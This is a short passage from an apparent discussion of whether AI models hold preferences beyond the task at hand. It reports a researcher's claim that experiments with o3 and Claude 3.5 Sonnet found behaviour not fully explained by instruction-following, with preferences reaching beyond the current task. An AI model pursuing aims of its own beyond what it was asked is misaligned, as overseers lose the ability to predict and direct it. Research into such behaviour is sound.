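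This pressure may apply only to one task at a time. The first participant observed that models trained to complete tasks don't seek out more, as they presumably would if they valued completing tasks. A researcher replied that in experiments with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instruction-following and confusion couldn't fully explain what the models did, and some of their preferences seemed to extend beyond the current task. If such preferences are weak or rare, a model could pursue one aim steadily for a month and another the next, depending on what people asked it to do.
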